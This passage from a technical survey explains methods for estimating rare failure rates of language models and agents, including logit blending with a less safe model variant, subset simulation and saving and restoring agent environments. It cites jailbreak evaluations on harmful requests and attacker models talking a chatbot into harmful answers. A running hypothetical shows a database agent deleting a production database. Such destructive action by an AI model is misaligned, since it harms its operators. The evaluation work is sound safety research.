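A method called logit path extrapolation dispenses with importance weights. It uses two models, the target and a less safe variant of it, and blends their logits, which are the scores a model converts into token probabilities:

$$z_\alpha = \alpha\, z_{\text{target}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{variant}}.$$

The blend is the target model at $\alpha = 1$. The evaluator measures the blend's failure rate at values of $\alpha$ where failures are common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extends the line to $\alpha = 1$ to estimate the target model's failure rate.

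The test used Qwen 3 4B as the target model, a variant of it that seldom refuses, and 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Only requests that the target never complied with in 100 tries were kept. These were divided by whether the target complied at least once in 100,000 tries, and each method was judged on how well it could tell the two groups apart. Logit path extrapolation did as well as naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts, and did better than importance sampling.

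Both comparisons are narrow. The importance sampling drew every token from the less safe variant, without the switching, mixing or tuning that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights. The measure of success depends only on how a method ranks the requests, so the score would have been the same if every estimate had been 1,000 times too high. The result is useful for deciding which requests to test further, but it doesn't establish that the estimated rates are accurate.

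Unlike splitting and importance sampling, the method is not guaranteed to be right on average. More samples make the line more precise, but if the true relationship is curved, the estimate converges to the wrong number. The straight line is a pattern observed in these experiments, and only at failure rates below 50%.

Small errors in the measured failure rates also grow when the fit is extended to $\alpha = 1$. Suppose the blend at $\alpha = 0.5$ fails in 10 of 100 rollouts and the blend at $\alpha = 0.6$ fails in 1 of 100. A line through those two points predicts a rate of one in a million for the target. If the second blend had failed twice, the prediction would be 32 in a million. Fitting more points reduces this problem, and the actual procedure measures the rate in steps of 0.05 in $\alpha$.

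A commenter on the method objected that the less safe variant may fail in different ways from the target. Suppose the failure is an insult. The target calls a user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 responses and a "numbskull" once in a million. The variant says "numbskull" constantly and "buffoon" almost never. As $\alpha$ falls, the evaluator fits the line to the rising rate of "numbskull" and predicts a rate of one in a million, which is 11 times too low. Importance sampling has the same under-coverage problem, but it would eventually draw a "buffoon" with a very large weight, which would correct the estimate.

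The commenter suggests fixing this with the last section's cap on how much more likely any token can become, though the cap might also break the straight-line pattern.

In principle, the evaluator could run a blended model as an agent, with the environment responding as usual, and count the runs that fail. The evaluator would not have to multiply ratios over the course of the run, which is an advantage for long tasks. However, it is unknown whether the logarithm of an agent's failure rate follows a straight line.

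### Why the reported gains cannot be ranked

The headline gains are 10 to 20, more than 800, and 30. They answer different questions:

| Method | Reported gain | Failure rates | Test of success | Cost of building the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | Down to about 1 in 10,000 | Ratio to a reference of 10,000 samples | Not counted |
| Iterative Unalignment | Over 800 times less computation | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion | 95% of estimates within a set factor of the true rate | Counted |
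| Logit path extrapolation | Up to 30 times fewer rollouts | Mostly below 1 in 100 | Correct ranking of requests | Search counted, variant model not |

Rarity alone could account for the differences in gain between the studies. If a method always needs 1,000 samples to estimate a failure rate within a factor of ten, its gain over naive Monte Carlo grows as failures become rarer. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, naive Monte Carlo needs about 30,000 samples for the same accuracy, so the gain is about 30. At 1 in 100 million, it needs about 300 million, so the gain is about 300,000.

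To compare the methods, researchers have to run them on the same failures with the same budget, as Liu and colleagues did in their Weighted Ensemble tests for Twisted SMC and activation steering (which they call LMTailRisk).

### Samplers on the same tasks

Xun and colleagues ran a broader comparison, drawing 50 million responses from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to each of 20 ordinary prompts. They searched the responses for seven easily detected behaviors, such as swearing, mentioning goblins or switching into Chinese, and selected 21 tasks with failure rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Because the billion stored responses include real examples of every failure, researchers can compare a proposal's failures directly with the target's own. In the other studies, they could do this only indirectly.

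The main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ from the target's failures to the proposal's. Importance sampling needs roughly $e^D$ failing samples, by a rule from Chatterjee and Diaconis. In one task, the prompt was a question about the meaning of "get sandbagged", and an answer counted as a failure if it contained a swear word, which happened about once in 18,000 responses. The divergence was 3.1 for a copy of the model trained on real failures, which implies about 22 failing samples. It was 25.1 for the best system prompt, which implies about 80 billion. For activation steering, it reached the benchmark's cap of 50, and the example output was mostly gibberish containing a swear word.

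The trained copy looks far better, but building it took 3.7 million model calls. About that many ordinary responses would contain roughly 200 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate to within 7%, so an evaluator who wanted only the rate would not need to train the copy.

The pattern held across the benchmark. Prompting and steering took little compute but stopped improving after about 100,000 calls. Training on real failures kept improving and matched them at about a million calls. None of the earlier training methods, including the one behind Twisted SMC, clearly beat training on real failures. Xun and colleagues conclude that no method they tested was faithful while using little compute. They didn't test Iterative Unalignment, which would have needed a surrogate that the benchmark doesn't supply.

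In a result that favors Angell and colleagues, Xun and colleagues blended a proposal with the target model for the opening tokens, then let the target finish the response. This lowered the divergence for every proposal they tried it on. Plain steering is therefore a poor stand-in for Angell and colleagues' full method.

Xun and colleagues also tested two behaviors that only a judge model could recognize, in responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Every method did worse than on the short tasks, although the behaviors were fairly common, at about 2 and 9 in 10,000. The methods did worse partly because the divergence adds up over the tokens of a response. Each response was still a single turn without tools.

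## Subset simulation and other Markov chain methods

Subset simulation searches for failures by making small random changes to the inputs of runs that have already come close to failing. Unlike importance sampling, which makes failures common by changing the model, it leaves the model unchanged and needs no proposal policy or token probabilities.

### The original method

In *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001), one of Au and Beck's test cases was a five-story building in an earthquake. The inputs are random numbers that describe the shaking. A simulator computes how the building responds, and the building fails if the response ever exceeds a limit. With typical settings, the method works like this:

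1. Draw 1,000 sets of inputs from their ordinary distribution, run the simulator on each and record a score, such as the largest movement.
2. Set the first level at the score that the top 100 runs reached.
3. Use the inputs of those 100 runs as seeds. Make a small random change to a seed's inputs and run the simulator again. If the new score is still beyond the level, the changed inputs become the next sample. If not, count the old inputs again.
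4. Continue from each seed until there are 1,000 samples beyond the level, including the seeds.
5. Set the next level at the top 100 of these, and repeat until at least 100 of the 1,000 samples fail.

Each level multiplies the estimate by 0.1, and the last factor is the fraction of samples that fail. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about four levels, or 4,600 runs.

The samples that descend from one seed form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each sample depends only on the one before it. Random changes alone would let the inputs drift toward values that are rare in reality. To prevent this, the sampler accepts a change from $z$ to $z'$ in any one input with probability $\min(1, f(z')/f(z))$, where $f$ is that input's ordinary probability density. The chain visits only inputs beyond the level and, in the long run, visits them in proportion to their ordinary probability.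 Au and Beck apply the rule to one input at a time. OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method* explains that the standard version, which accepts or rejects all the changes together, becomes inefficient when there are many inputs.

Neighboring samples in a chain are similar, so they carry less information than independent ones. Each level's term in the idealized variance formula for splitting therefore grows to about

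$$\frac{1-p_k}{N p_k}\,(1+\gamma_k),$$

where $\gamma_k$ is zero for independent samples and grows with the correlation. For the 4,600-run test, independent samples would give a relative error of about 21%. If $\gamma_k$ were 3 at every level after the initial draw, the error would be about 39%. Naive Monte Carlo with 4,600 runs would have an error of about 470%.

Subset simulation takes a finished run, changes its inputs slightly, and repeats the whole run, whereas multilevel splitting continues unfinished runs. Subset simulation therefore doesn't need snapshots, and its score can depend on how the run ended. But every proposed change requires a complete new run, even if the sampler then rejects the change.

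### Small changes to an agent's run

To use this method on an agent, an evaluator has to express the rollout as a function of some inputs, such as the random numbers used to sample tokens. A program can sample a token by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per possible token, each as long as that token's probability, then drawing a random number $u_t$ in that range and taking the token whose interval contains it. If the environment has no randomness of its own, the task and the list $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ determine the entire rollout. The evaluator can then change each number slightly and run the agent again.

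Even small nudges can produce a very different run, because one changed token can alter everything after it. Suppose the nudges are large enough to give each token a 1% chance of changing. In a run of 2,000 tokens, the first change comes after about 100 tokens on average. The model then has different text as input, so the remaining random numbers select from different probabilities. If the nudges are small enough to make that chance 0.05%, about 37% of the new runs are identical to the old one, and the rest match it up to a random point and then diverge. A slightly different earthquake makes a building sway slightly differently, but no size of nudge guarantees a similarly small change in an agent's run. Depending on the agent, the new run may still do much the same thing in different words.

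So nudging the random numbers is much like cutting the run at a random point and generating the rest again. Suppose the database agent lists the production database 30% of the way through a run and writes the bad script at 60%, and writing the script reaches the current level. If the cut comes after the script, the run always stays beyond the level. The agent writes another bad script 1 time in 20 after a cut between the listing and the script, but only 1 time in 2,000 after a cut before the listing. The chain would take about 67 moves to get a new script and about 6,700 to get a new listing. Most of its samples would share their early steps, as copies do in splitting.

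The evaluator could instead vary the prompt and have the model always choose its top-ranked token. The run then depends only on the prompt, but changing one word of the prompt can also lead the agent to take different actions.

### Image classifiers

Images suit the method better, because a slight change in a pixel usually changes a classifier's output only slightly. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) estimated how often random changes to an input make a network err. They called their method adaptive multilevel splitting, although it changes inputs rather than continuing unfinished runs. For images, the score was the network's highest output for a wrong answer minus its output for the original answer, so a score of zero or more meant an error.

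Webb and colleagues tested their method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already determined by formal proof which of 500 properties the network could violate. Naive Monte Carlo with 10 billion samples missed 8 of the 172 violable properties. Their method found violations of all 172 and of none of the other 328, and a typical run took about 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes. On image classifiers, its estimates closely matched those of naive Monte Carlo wherever errors were common enough to compare the two.

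In the collision test, this accuracy took 10 million evaluations per level, because each of the 10,000 samples took 1,000 small steps. A small network can run that many in seconds. For an agent that fails once in 100,000 rollouts, the same settings would require about 40 million rollouts, whereas naive Monte Carlo needs 10 million for a relative error of 10%. Fewer steps would leave the samples closer to their seeds. Webb and colleagues found that images with more pixels needed more steps for comparable accuracy.

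### Random prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applies subset simulation to prompts. Its system, RARETRAP, draws 200 normally distributed random numbers and uses them to choose 40 points in the embedding space of a small language model, where each token has a position. It then replaces each point with the nearest token. The resulting 40 tokens are the prompt, and they need not form a sentence. The target model answers with its top-ranked token at every step, so the 200 numbers determine the response. The Markov chain moves by making small changes to these numbers.

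The failures were responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that consisted almost entirely of repetition. Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on both, and two commercial models on length alone. These are some of the results for length:

| Model | Embeddings used to build prompts | Estimated rate | Responses used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 200 |
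| Nemotron Nano 9B | Its own | 54.5% | 200 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.93% | 2,800 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.034% | 3,700 |

RARETRAP first tries 200 prompts and stops if at least 20 of them cause the failure, as happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models. The estimates from as few as 200 evaluations mentioned in the paper's abstract therefore come from plain sampling. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, put the probability of rare events at roughly 1 in 1,000 or less, and only four of the paper's main estimates are that low.

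Subset simulation is most useful in cases like Claude Sonnet 4.6, where 3,700 ordinary prompts would produce about one response of 20,000 tokens. RARETRAP reached that length through intermediate levels at 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. For GPT-5.4, 1,900 ordinary prompts would produce about 25 such responses and a relative error of 20%, so subset simulation could add little. The commercial models used their normal random sampling, so their estimates average over the randomness in the responses as well as over the prompts.

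Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with naive Monte Carlo in four configurations. In each, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from naive Monte Carlo. They claim accuracy only for the range of rates in those comparisons. In another test, on the model OLMo-3-7B, the median response length rose from 69 tokens in the initial sample to 651 among the changed prompts that the sampler accepted at the first level. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sampler accepted only prompts whose responses had at least 479 tokens, which guaranteed a large increase. The share of changed prompts that the sampler accepted would show whether small changes kept responses long. Tied scores can also bias the levels, and RARETRAP doesn't correct for them.

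The paper states that its probabilities are "not estimates of deployment prevalence." The rates in the table depend heavily on the embeddings used, and a different set changed the rate for the same Nemotron model by a factor of almost 60. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, so they were not typical of what users send. The rates are useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts. Estimating a rate for the database agent would require a generator that produces realistic cleanup tasks and turns small changes in its random numbers into similar tasks.

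### Learning the score

Length and repetition were natural scores for RARETRAP. Many failures have no natural score, so *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tries to learn one from labeled examples. An encoder converts each sample into a vector, and a simple function of that vector measures how close the sample is to known failures.

Wang and colleagues first tested their learned scores on altered images of handwritten digits. The classifier's average error rate was 0.403%, and the five best scores gave average estimates between 0.402% and 0.403%. Conventional subset simulation, with settings from an earlier study, gave 0.96%. Wang and colleagues attribute that error to a badly placed threshold. Webb and colleagues found close agreement on similar images, which also suggests that the settings were at fault. The learned scores used more than 660,000 evaluations per image. The same number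 of ordinary samples would contain about 2,700 errors on average, so the experiment shows that the method is accurate at an error rate that naive Monte Carlo could easily measure.

In their language-model experiment, an attacking model spent up to 20 turns trying to talk Llama-3.1-8B into harmful answers. The conversations involved no tools. Attacks succeeded in 5% to 25% of cases, depending on the turn, which isn't rare. Wang and colleagues made the event rare by assuming that only a small fraction $\eta$ of users are attackers:

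$$P(\text{harmful answer}) \approx \eta \times P(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{attack}).$$

With $\eta$ = 1 in 1,000, the rates fall to between 5 and 25 in 100,000. The best score reproduced the reference rates with an average error of 2.6%, although the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. However, an evaluator could use a few hundred conversations to measure the success rate of attacks and multiply that rate by $\eta$, without subset simulation.

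The method also relies on labeled failures to correct its result. It estimates how often the learned score exceeds a threshold, then multiplies that rate by the score's precision (the share of cases above the threshold that are real failures) and divides by its recall (the share of real failures above the threshold). When Wang and colleagues switched to another style of attack and kept the old correction, the estimate was 42% too low. Recalculating the correction from labeled examples of the new attack cut the error to about 3%. There would be no examples to label for a failure that nobody has seen.

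They also prove that, however early the evaluator stops, the estimate is no more than 20 times the true probability, with 95% confidence. The proof assumes that the estimated probability at each level is not too high on average, which may not be true of the Markov chain estimates. Even when this assumption holds, the bound does not rule out estimates that are too low, which would worry a safety evaluator more.

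### Markov chains over whole responses

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, apply a Markov chain directly to a model's responses. Each move cuts the current response at a random token and has the target model write the rest again. If the old response has score $s$ and the new one $s'$, the sampler accepts the new one with probability

$$\min\left(1, e^{b(s'-s)}\right).$$

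With a positive bias $b$, the chain favors high scores but sometimes accepts a lower one, whereas subset simulation rejects any sample that scores below the current level. Calculating the acceptance probability doesn't require token probabilities, because the target model generates the new text and those probabilities cancel.

In the long run, the chain visits each response in proportion to its ordinary probability times $e^{bs}$, so the evaluator can correct for the bias by weighting each response by $e^{-bs}$. These weights are correct only up to an unknown constant. Dorman and colleagues run chains at ten strengths of bias, chosen so that their samples overlap, and combine these samples with ordinary responses to estimate the constant for each strength.

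They tested this on TinyStories-8M, a smaller version of the story model from the Weighted Ensemble tests, with one main opening and 100-token responses. They used two scores, the text's reading difficulty and the response's log probability. The chains generated about as many tokens as 4.2 million ordinary responses, but reached far more extreme scores and gave much narrower confidence intervals at those scores. They also found a failure in which the model repeated syllables ("Trurururu") while still giving the text a high probability.

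Ordinary sampling couldn't verify the estimates for the rarest failures, and using only half of each chain changed some of them by nearly their full value. Dorman and colleagues conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. They add that a failure absent from almost every response needs a smoother substitute score.

Yang and colleagues later tried the method on five of their single-token events, with ten-token responses from GPT-2. For the smooth score, they used the surrogate from their own method, computed with the target model's probabilities. With 128,000 responses per event, the chains estimated a rate of 60 in 100,000 for an event with a true rate of 62 in 100,000, and 0.74 in 100,000 for one with a true rate of 1.1 in 100,000. For the three rarer events, with rates from 1.8 in a million down to 1.4 in 100 million, the chains never produced the token, so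 the estimates were zero.

Yang and colleagues attribute the zeros to isolated failures being hard to find through local changes. The bias may also have been too weak. In the two successful cases, the token appeared only 1.7 and 5.8 times as often as in ordinary responses. Even with a 5.8-fold increase, 128,000 responses would contain the 1.8-in-a-million event only about once. Yang and colleagues used the same ten biases for every event and didn't tune them, so a stronger bias might have worked better.

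### Chains that stay in one failure mode

A Markov chain gives the right answer only if it mixes, meaning that it visits every important region in the right proportion. Mixing is hard when failures fall into separate modes with few near-misses between them.

Suppose the input is one number from the standard normal distribution, and a system fails if the number is above 4 or below −3.5. The true failure rate is about 26 in 100,000, mostly from the negative side. Suppose also that the score rises steadily on the positive side but stays at zero on the negative side until the system fails. With 1,000 initial samples, there is a 79% chance that none is below −3.5. In that case, the first level is at about 1.3, and every seed is positive. A chain could reach the negative failures only by jumping from above 1.3 to below −3.5 in one step, which almost never happens because its steps are small. The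 resulting estimate is about 3 in 100,000, an eighth of the true rate. OpenTURNS cites similar counterexamples, in which subset simulation doesn't converge to the true probability.

The database agent has the same problem even with a score that covers both of its routes to deletion. If a chain's current run deletes the database with the bad script, the chain can reach a deletion through the account switch only if the sampler cuts the run early and the agent then happens to switch accounts and run the cleanup command. That happens about twice in 100,000 attempts. At the failure level, moving between unrelated modes is roughly as rare as reaching the new mode from the start, so the proportion of each mode in the final sample depends mostly on which seeds survived the earlier levels.

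Standard checks may not reveal that the chains have missed a mode. The Gelman–Rubin statistic, which both Dorman and Yang used, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It can show that some chains are stuck in one mode and some in another, but not that every chain has missed the same mode, because the chains then give similar results. Yang and colleagues point out that chains can pass this check without ever producing the event. Confidence intervals calculated from the same chains don't account for the missed mode either.

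Dorman and colleagues suggest parallel tempering, which runs chains at several strengths of bias and lets them swap samples. A weakly biased chain can move between modes and pass the samples it finds to a more strongly biased one. For the database agent, a chain with almost no bias would find the account switch about once in 500 fresh runs. But the more strongly biased chains would soon discard it unless the score rated the switch as dangerous.

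## Saving and restoring an agent's environment

Subset simulation can rerun an agent from the start, but multilevel splitting and Weighted Ensemble sampling have to continue a run from the middle, so they have to restore the agent's environment as well as its transcript. If the restored environment differs slightly from the original, the agent may fail more or less often, and running more copies doesn't remove the resulting error in the estimated failure rate.

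### What counts as a faithful copy

A restored copy is faithful if everything that could happen next is exactly as likely as it would have been without the interruption. For a run in state $s$ and any set $B$ of possible continuations, this means

$$P(B \mid \text{restored from } s) = P(B \mid \text{uninterrupted from } s).$$

*Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) branches agents' runs to train them, and calls this property snapshot fidelity. Its proof that the training signal is unbiased relies on the property, which it assumes without testing. An evaluator who wants only a failure rate can rely on a weaker condition, that the copy has the same probability of failure, $V(s)$, as the original. The copy can have a new process ID, for example, if that doesn't affect what the agent does.

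Each copy needs new random numbers for events after the snapshot, because copies that all repeated what the original did next would be no more informative than one. The definition allows copies to diverge in this way. Each copy must still keep the results of random choices made before the snapshot. For example, if the test environment filled the cloud account with randomly generated resources at the start, the account should contain the same resources in every copy.

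Most programs compute their random numbers from a stored state. A snapshot of a program's memory includes that state, so all copies restored from it will draw the same numbers until the evaluator gives each one a new seed. The evaluator does not replace a seed that belongs to the task, such as one written into a project's tests, because ordinary rollouts would share it too.

### What a snapshot has to hold

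| Part of the state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Conversation context, as the model would read it next | The copy loses an instruction, or reads a full log where the original would have read a summary |
| Hidden reasoning | An agent that planned to check with the user forgets the plan, and the estimate is too high |
| Agent memory, such as notes kept between tasks | If the notes stay as they are now, the copy can read what the original learned later |
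| Files, including installed packages | Commands fail that would have worked |
| Running processes | A command-line session returns to its default account and settings |
| Network connections | The next request returns an error, and the agent changes its plan |
| Clocks | Passwords expire, and a rule to delete copies over a day old selects more of them |
| Random seeds | Copies repeat one another, or regenerated test data no longer matches the transcript |
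| Simulated users | A new user has a different hidden goal and refuses a request that the first would have approved |
| Outside services | The transcript describes a cloud account that has since changed |

Hidden reasoning is hard to save because some commercial models don't return it. Some agent software also discards old reasoning between turns in normal use. In that case, the snapshot should discard it too, so that the model reads what it would have read next.

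Leaving a running process out of the saved state can hide an entire route to failure. Suppose the choice of account in the account-switch example exists only in the command-line session's memory. An evaluator who forked at the switch but restored only the files and the transcript would put every copy back in the default account, so no copy would delete the database, however many the evaluator ran.

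A snapshot that holds every part can still be wrong if the parts come from different moments. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how 12 agent systems save their work. LangGraph and CrewAI save the conversation and the progress of the workflow, Hermes and Cline save mainly project files, and E2B saves a whole virtual machine. In one of their examples, a coding agent removes malware from a repository, scans the result and records that it is clean. If a restore brings back the old files but keeps the new record, the agent may release the malware as verified. No ordinary run could have produced that combination of files and record. Cline lets users restore files and conversation separately, so such mismatches are easy to produce. Wu, Li and colleagues tested five systems on 347 recorded tasks and found that failures after a restore were common.

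Waiting for a tool to finish before saving is not always enough, because an agent may request several tool calls in one turn, before seeing any of their results. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a snapshot taken between those calls has no matching conversation from which the model could continue.

### Techniques for restoring

A layered file system keeps a read-only base with a writable layer on top. When the agent changes a file, the system stores the new version in the top layer. To take a snapshot, it freezes the top layer and adds an empty one. To restore the snapshot, it gives each copy of the environment its own empty layer on top of the frozen ones, so the copies share the saved files but can't overwrite one another's changes.

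SPROUT saves the whole disk this way after every turn, then starts each copy in a newly booted virtual machine. Booting erases whatever was in memory, so SPROUT forbids background processes and requires every command to finish before the turn ends. An evaluator can adopt these rules only if the deployed agent also follows them.

Process checkpointing saves running programs. A tool called CRIU pauses a program, writes its memory and list of open files to disk, and later rebuilds the program from that record. The operating system's fork operation is faster. It duplicates a program in memory, and the two copies share that memory until one of them changes something. But fork copies only one of a program's threads, which are parallel strands of work. Open network connections cause trouble for both methods because the other end is on a different computer.

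A virtual machine snapshot pauses a simulated computer and saves its memory, disk and device state. It is the most complete of these techniques because it includes background processes and the operating system. The copies need new random seeds, and the experimenter must choose what time their clocks show. If a clock shows the time of the snapshot, the agent notices no gap, but outside servers may reject requests that carry an old time.

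Replay saves only a list of actions. The evaluator starts from the original environment, reruns the recorded commands and gives the model the recorded transcript. This rebuilds live processes and opens new connections, but it works only if each command has the same effect the second time. An installer may fetch a newer package, and a command that sent an email will send another. Comparing each new output with the recorded one catches some of these differences.

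### DeltaBox

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, combine a layered file system with process checkpointing, inside a virtual machine. Earlier systems were slow because they saved everything at every step. In the runs that Dong and colleagues measured, a step changed on average only 12.2% of the agent program's memory and about 0.005% of its files. DeltaBox saves these changes as follows:

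1. It waits until the agent has finished an action and is about to wait for the model's response.
2. It forks the agent's program and freezes the new copy as a template.
3. It freezes the top file layer and adds an empty one.
4. It writes a CRIU record to disk in the background as a backup.

To restore a saved state, DeltaBox stops the current program, switches back to the saved file layers and forks the template. It then resends the request to the model, so each copy can receive a different response.

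The tests used recorded tree searches, in which an agent tries one software repair, backs up and tries another. The tasks came from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and were grouped by the software they involved: the web framework Django, the algebra library SymPy, scientific libraries such as Astropy, and small tools such as pytest. A search contained about 26 saves and 28 restores on average.

| System | Average time to save (ms) | Average time to restore (ms) |
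|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 | 1.86 |
| CRIU with file copies | 568 | 610 |
| E2B (virtual machine) | 1,072 | 425 |
| CubeSandbox (virtual machine) | 840 | 644 |
| Firecracker (virtual machine) with disk snapshots | 648 | 2,568 |
| Replay with file copies | 313 | 14,221 |

DeltaBox restores took from 1.46 ms for the small tools to 2.23 ms for Django. If DeltaBox has discarded a template to free memory, it restores from disk, which took 9.29 ms. It can also fork one template into as many as 64 copies, at 0.55 to 5.1 ms each.

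Fast restores matter for tree search but much less for estimating a failure rate. The 1,700-run test of the database agent needs 700 restores, which would take about five minutes in total with E2B and under three hours with replay. If a full rollout takes ten minutes, the 1,000 starting rollouts alone take about a week of agent time. An evaluator should therefore choose the technique that saves the environment most completely.

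DeltaBox runs all the copies of a task in one virtual machine. The copies share the operating system's kernel, any files outside the task's repository, and the program that handles network traffic, and DeltaBox restores none of these. Command-line tools for cloud services often record the current account in a file in the user's home directory. If one copy of the database agent changed that file to the production account, the other copies would start using that account too. DeltaBox also can't undo anything the agent has done to a remote database.

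DeltaBox passed all 61 of Dong and colleagues' file system checks, which covered cases such as files that the agent had deleted but still held open. The checks show that DeltaBox restores the right files, but they don't measure whether restored agents go on to behave like uninterrupted ones.

### Permissions when a run forks

An agent's permissions are also part of its state, and copying them can be dangerous. If a user has approved one payment, 50 copies of that approval would allow 50 payments. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a layer of software that sits between the agent and the computer and prevents this. Its checkpoints include the agent's messages, memory, tools and permissions, as well as any action the model has chosen but the software has not yet carried out. They exclude the state of outside services.

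When Agent libOS forks a checkpoint, it gives the copy a new identity and discards the waiting actions. It then checks the saved permissions against the current ones and removes any that are revoked, expired or limited to a certain number of uses, so the copy can have fewer permissions than the original had.

These are sensible rules for a deployed agent, but they make the copy behave differently from the original. Suppose a user has just approved a single delete command. The original would delete the production database, but a copy without that approval could not, so the estimate would be too low. Discarding a waiting action has a similar effect, because the model has to generate a new action in the copy, and that action may be harmless. An evaluator can avoid the first problem by giving each copy the original's exact permissions, which is safe if every copy has its own sealed environment.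 Saving before the model responds avoids the second.

Agent libOS records external effects but doesn't reverse them. Before it contacts an outside service, it records the action it is about to take, and afterwards it records whether the action succeeded, failed or had an unknown result. After a crash it never blindly repeats an action whose result is unknown, because the service may already have carried it out. An evaluator could use such records to find which runs had changed something outside the sandbox before the snapshot.

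### What cannot be restored

Restoring a computer doesn't take back an email that someone has read. *ACRFence* treats this as a case of the output commit problem in computer science, where a system can't undo what it has sent out by returning to an earlier state. *DART* (2026) distinguishes a restore that is mechanically possible from one that still makes sense given later commitments and outside effects. For example, if the database agent has told a customer that the cleanup is finished, an evaluator can restore the old files, but the customer will still believe the message.

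Forking multiplies such effects. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that agents inevitably produce different tool calls after a restore, so software that checks for duplicate requests can miss them. Wu, Li and colleagues caused a double payment by restoring and resuming an agent with LangGraph. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

Someone else runs a live website, and it changes independently of the experiment. It may also react to the copies of the agent, for example by blocking an account after the twentieth login. A real person remembers being asked a question, so 50 copies can't get independent first answers from the same person.

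The evaluator therefore has to replace outside services with private copies or simulated responses, or fork only runs that haven't yet affected anything outside. The last option needs care because it leaves out runs that have already had outside effects, and those may be the most dangerous. The failure itself is easier to handle, because a program can intercept the command that would delete the production database, count a failure and end the run. Nothing after that command has to be realistic.

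### Checking the restored state

The most direct check compares the restored state with the original. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Two Actions from One State*, where they restored a simulated scene and tried two different actions from it. They list positions, velocities, contacts, goals and the controller's internal state among the things to restore, because any omission would look like an effect of the action. On 200 saved states of Reacher, a simulated arm, joint positions and velocities matched to within $4.45 \times 10^{-16}$, about the size of a computer's rounding error. The images differed by 0.0199, just under the limit of 0.02. Wu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this check validates only Reacher, and their main results come from other environments.

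In another experiment, screening after restoration removed 6 of 200 states in one environment and 3 of 200 in another. Removing states could bias a failure-rate estimate, because the states that are hardest to restore may be those with live sessions and half-finished work. If a snapshot fails its check, the evaluator can instead let the original run continue alone with its full weight, which keeps the splitting estimate unbiased.

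For agents that operate a desktop, *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores a short signature with each virtual machine snapshot. The signature lists the active applications, window layout, relevant files and controller data. Comparing signatures would reveal a missing window but not an expired password.

### Comparing restored and uninterrupted runs

A behavioral test can detect errors that nobody thought to list. An evaluator runs many independent rollouts, saves each one at a chosen point, lets it continue, and restores one copy of it in a separate environment. The evaluator then compares how often the originals and the copies reach a later outcome, such as the next level or the failure. If restoring is faithful, each original and its copy are two independent continuations of the same state, so the two rates should differ only by chance. A third group of rollouts that are never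 saved would show whether saving disturbs the agent, for instance by pausing it for a second.

Let $q$ be the rate among the originals and $q'$ the rate among the copies. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{q(1-q) + q'(1-q')}{(q-q')^2}$$

pairs.

| Rate in uninterrupted runs | Pairs to detect a rate half as high | Pairs to detect a rate 20% lower |
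|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 385 |
| 5% | 900 | 6,700 |
| 2% | 2,300 | 17,000 |
| 0.1% | 47,000 | 350,000 |

The formula treats the two groups as unrelated, so it slightly overstates the number of pairs if some saved states are more dangerous than others. Running many copies of each state would reduce the number of originals by a third to a half.

Small biases are worth detecting because they multiply. If copies progress 20% less often than they should at each of five restored levels, the final estimate is $0.8^5$, or about a third, of the true rate.

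The test needs the most rollouts at the rarely reached states where it matters most. Only 1 rollout in 2,000 reaches the point where the database agent has written the bad script, and 1 in 50 of those ends in deletion. Detecting a halving of that 1-in-50 rate takes 2,300 pairs, which requires about 4.6 million starting rollouts. Those rollouts would contain about 46 deletions, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 15% without splitting.

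A version that takes less compute uses a point that every rollout reaches, such as the tenth tool call, and a common outcome, such as whether the agent finishes the task within an hour. If that outcome occurs in 50% of rollouts, 385 rollouts and their copies would be enough to detect a 20% drop. This would probably catch broken connections and missing packages, but it would miss the lost account switch, which affects only 1 rollout in 500.

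The evaluator can test restoration directly on a dangerous state by comparing two methods. For a single bad-script state, they could restore 2,300 copies from a virtual machine snapshot, rebuild another 2,300 by replay, and compare the deletion rates. A clear difference would show that at least one method is unfaithful. Agreement would be weaker evidence that both are faithful, because they could share a defect, such as a clock that shows the wrong day.

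## Experiments that restart agents part-way through a task

An evaluator who can restore an agent faithfully must still use the restarted copies' behavior to estimate the failure rate of ordinary rollouts. In most experiments that restart agents, researchers report only the failure rate conditional on starting from states they chose. The failure rate of ordinary rollouts also depends on how often those rollouts reach the chosen states.

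### From a conditional rate to an overall rate

A near-miss state is an intermediate state from which failure is much more likely than from the start. Let $A$ be the event that a rollout reaches one, and $F$ the event that it fails. Then

$$P(F) = P(A)\,P(F \mid A) + P(F \text{ and not } A).$$

The last term covers failures that bypass the near-miss states.

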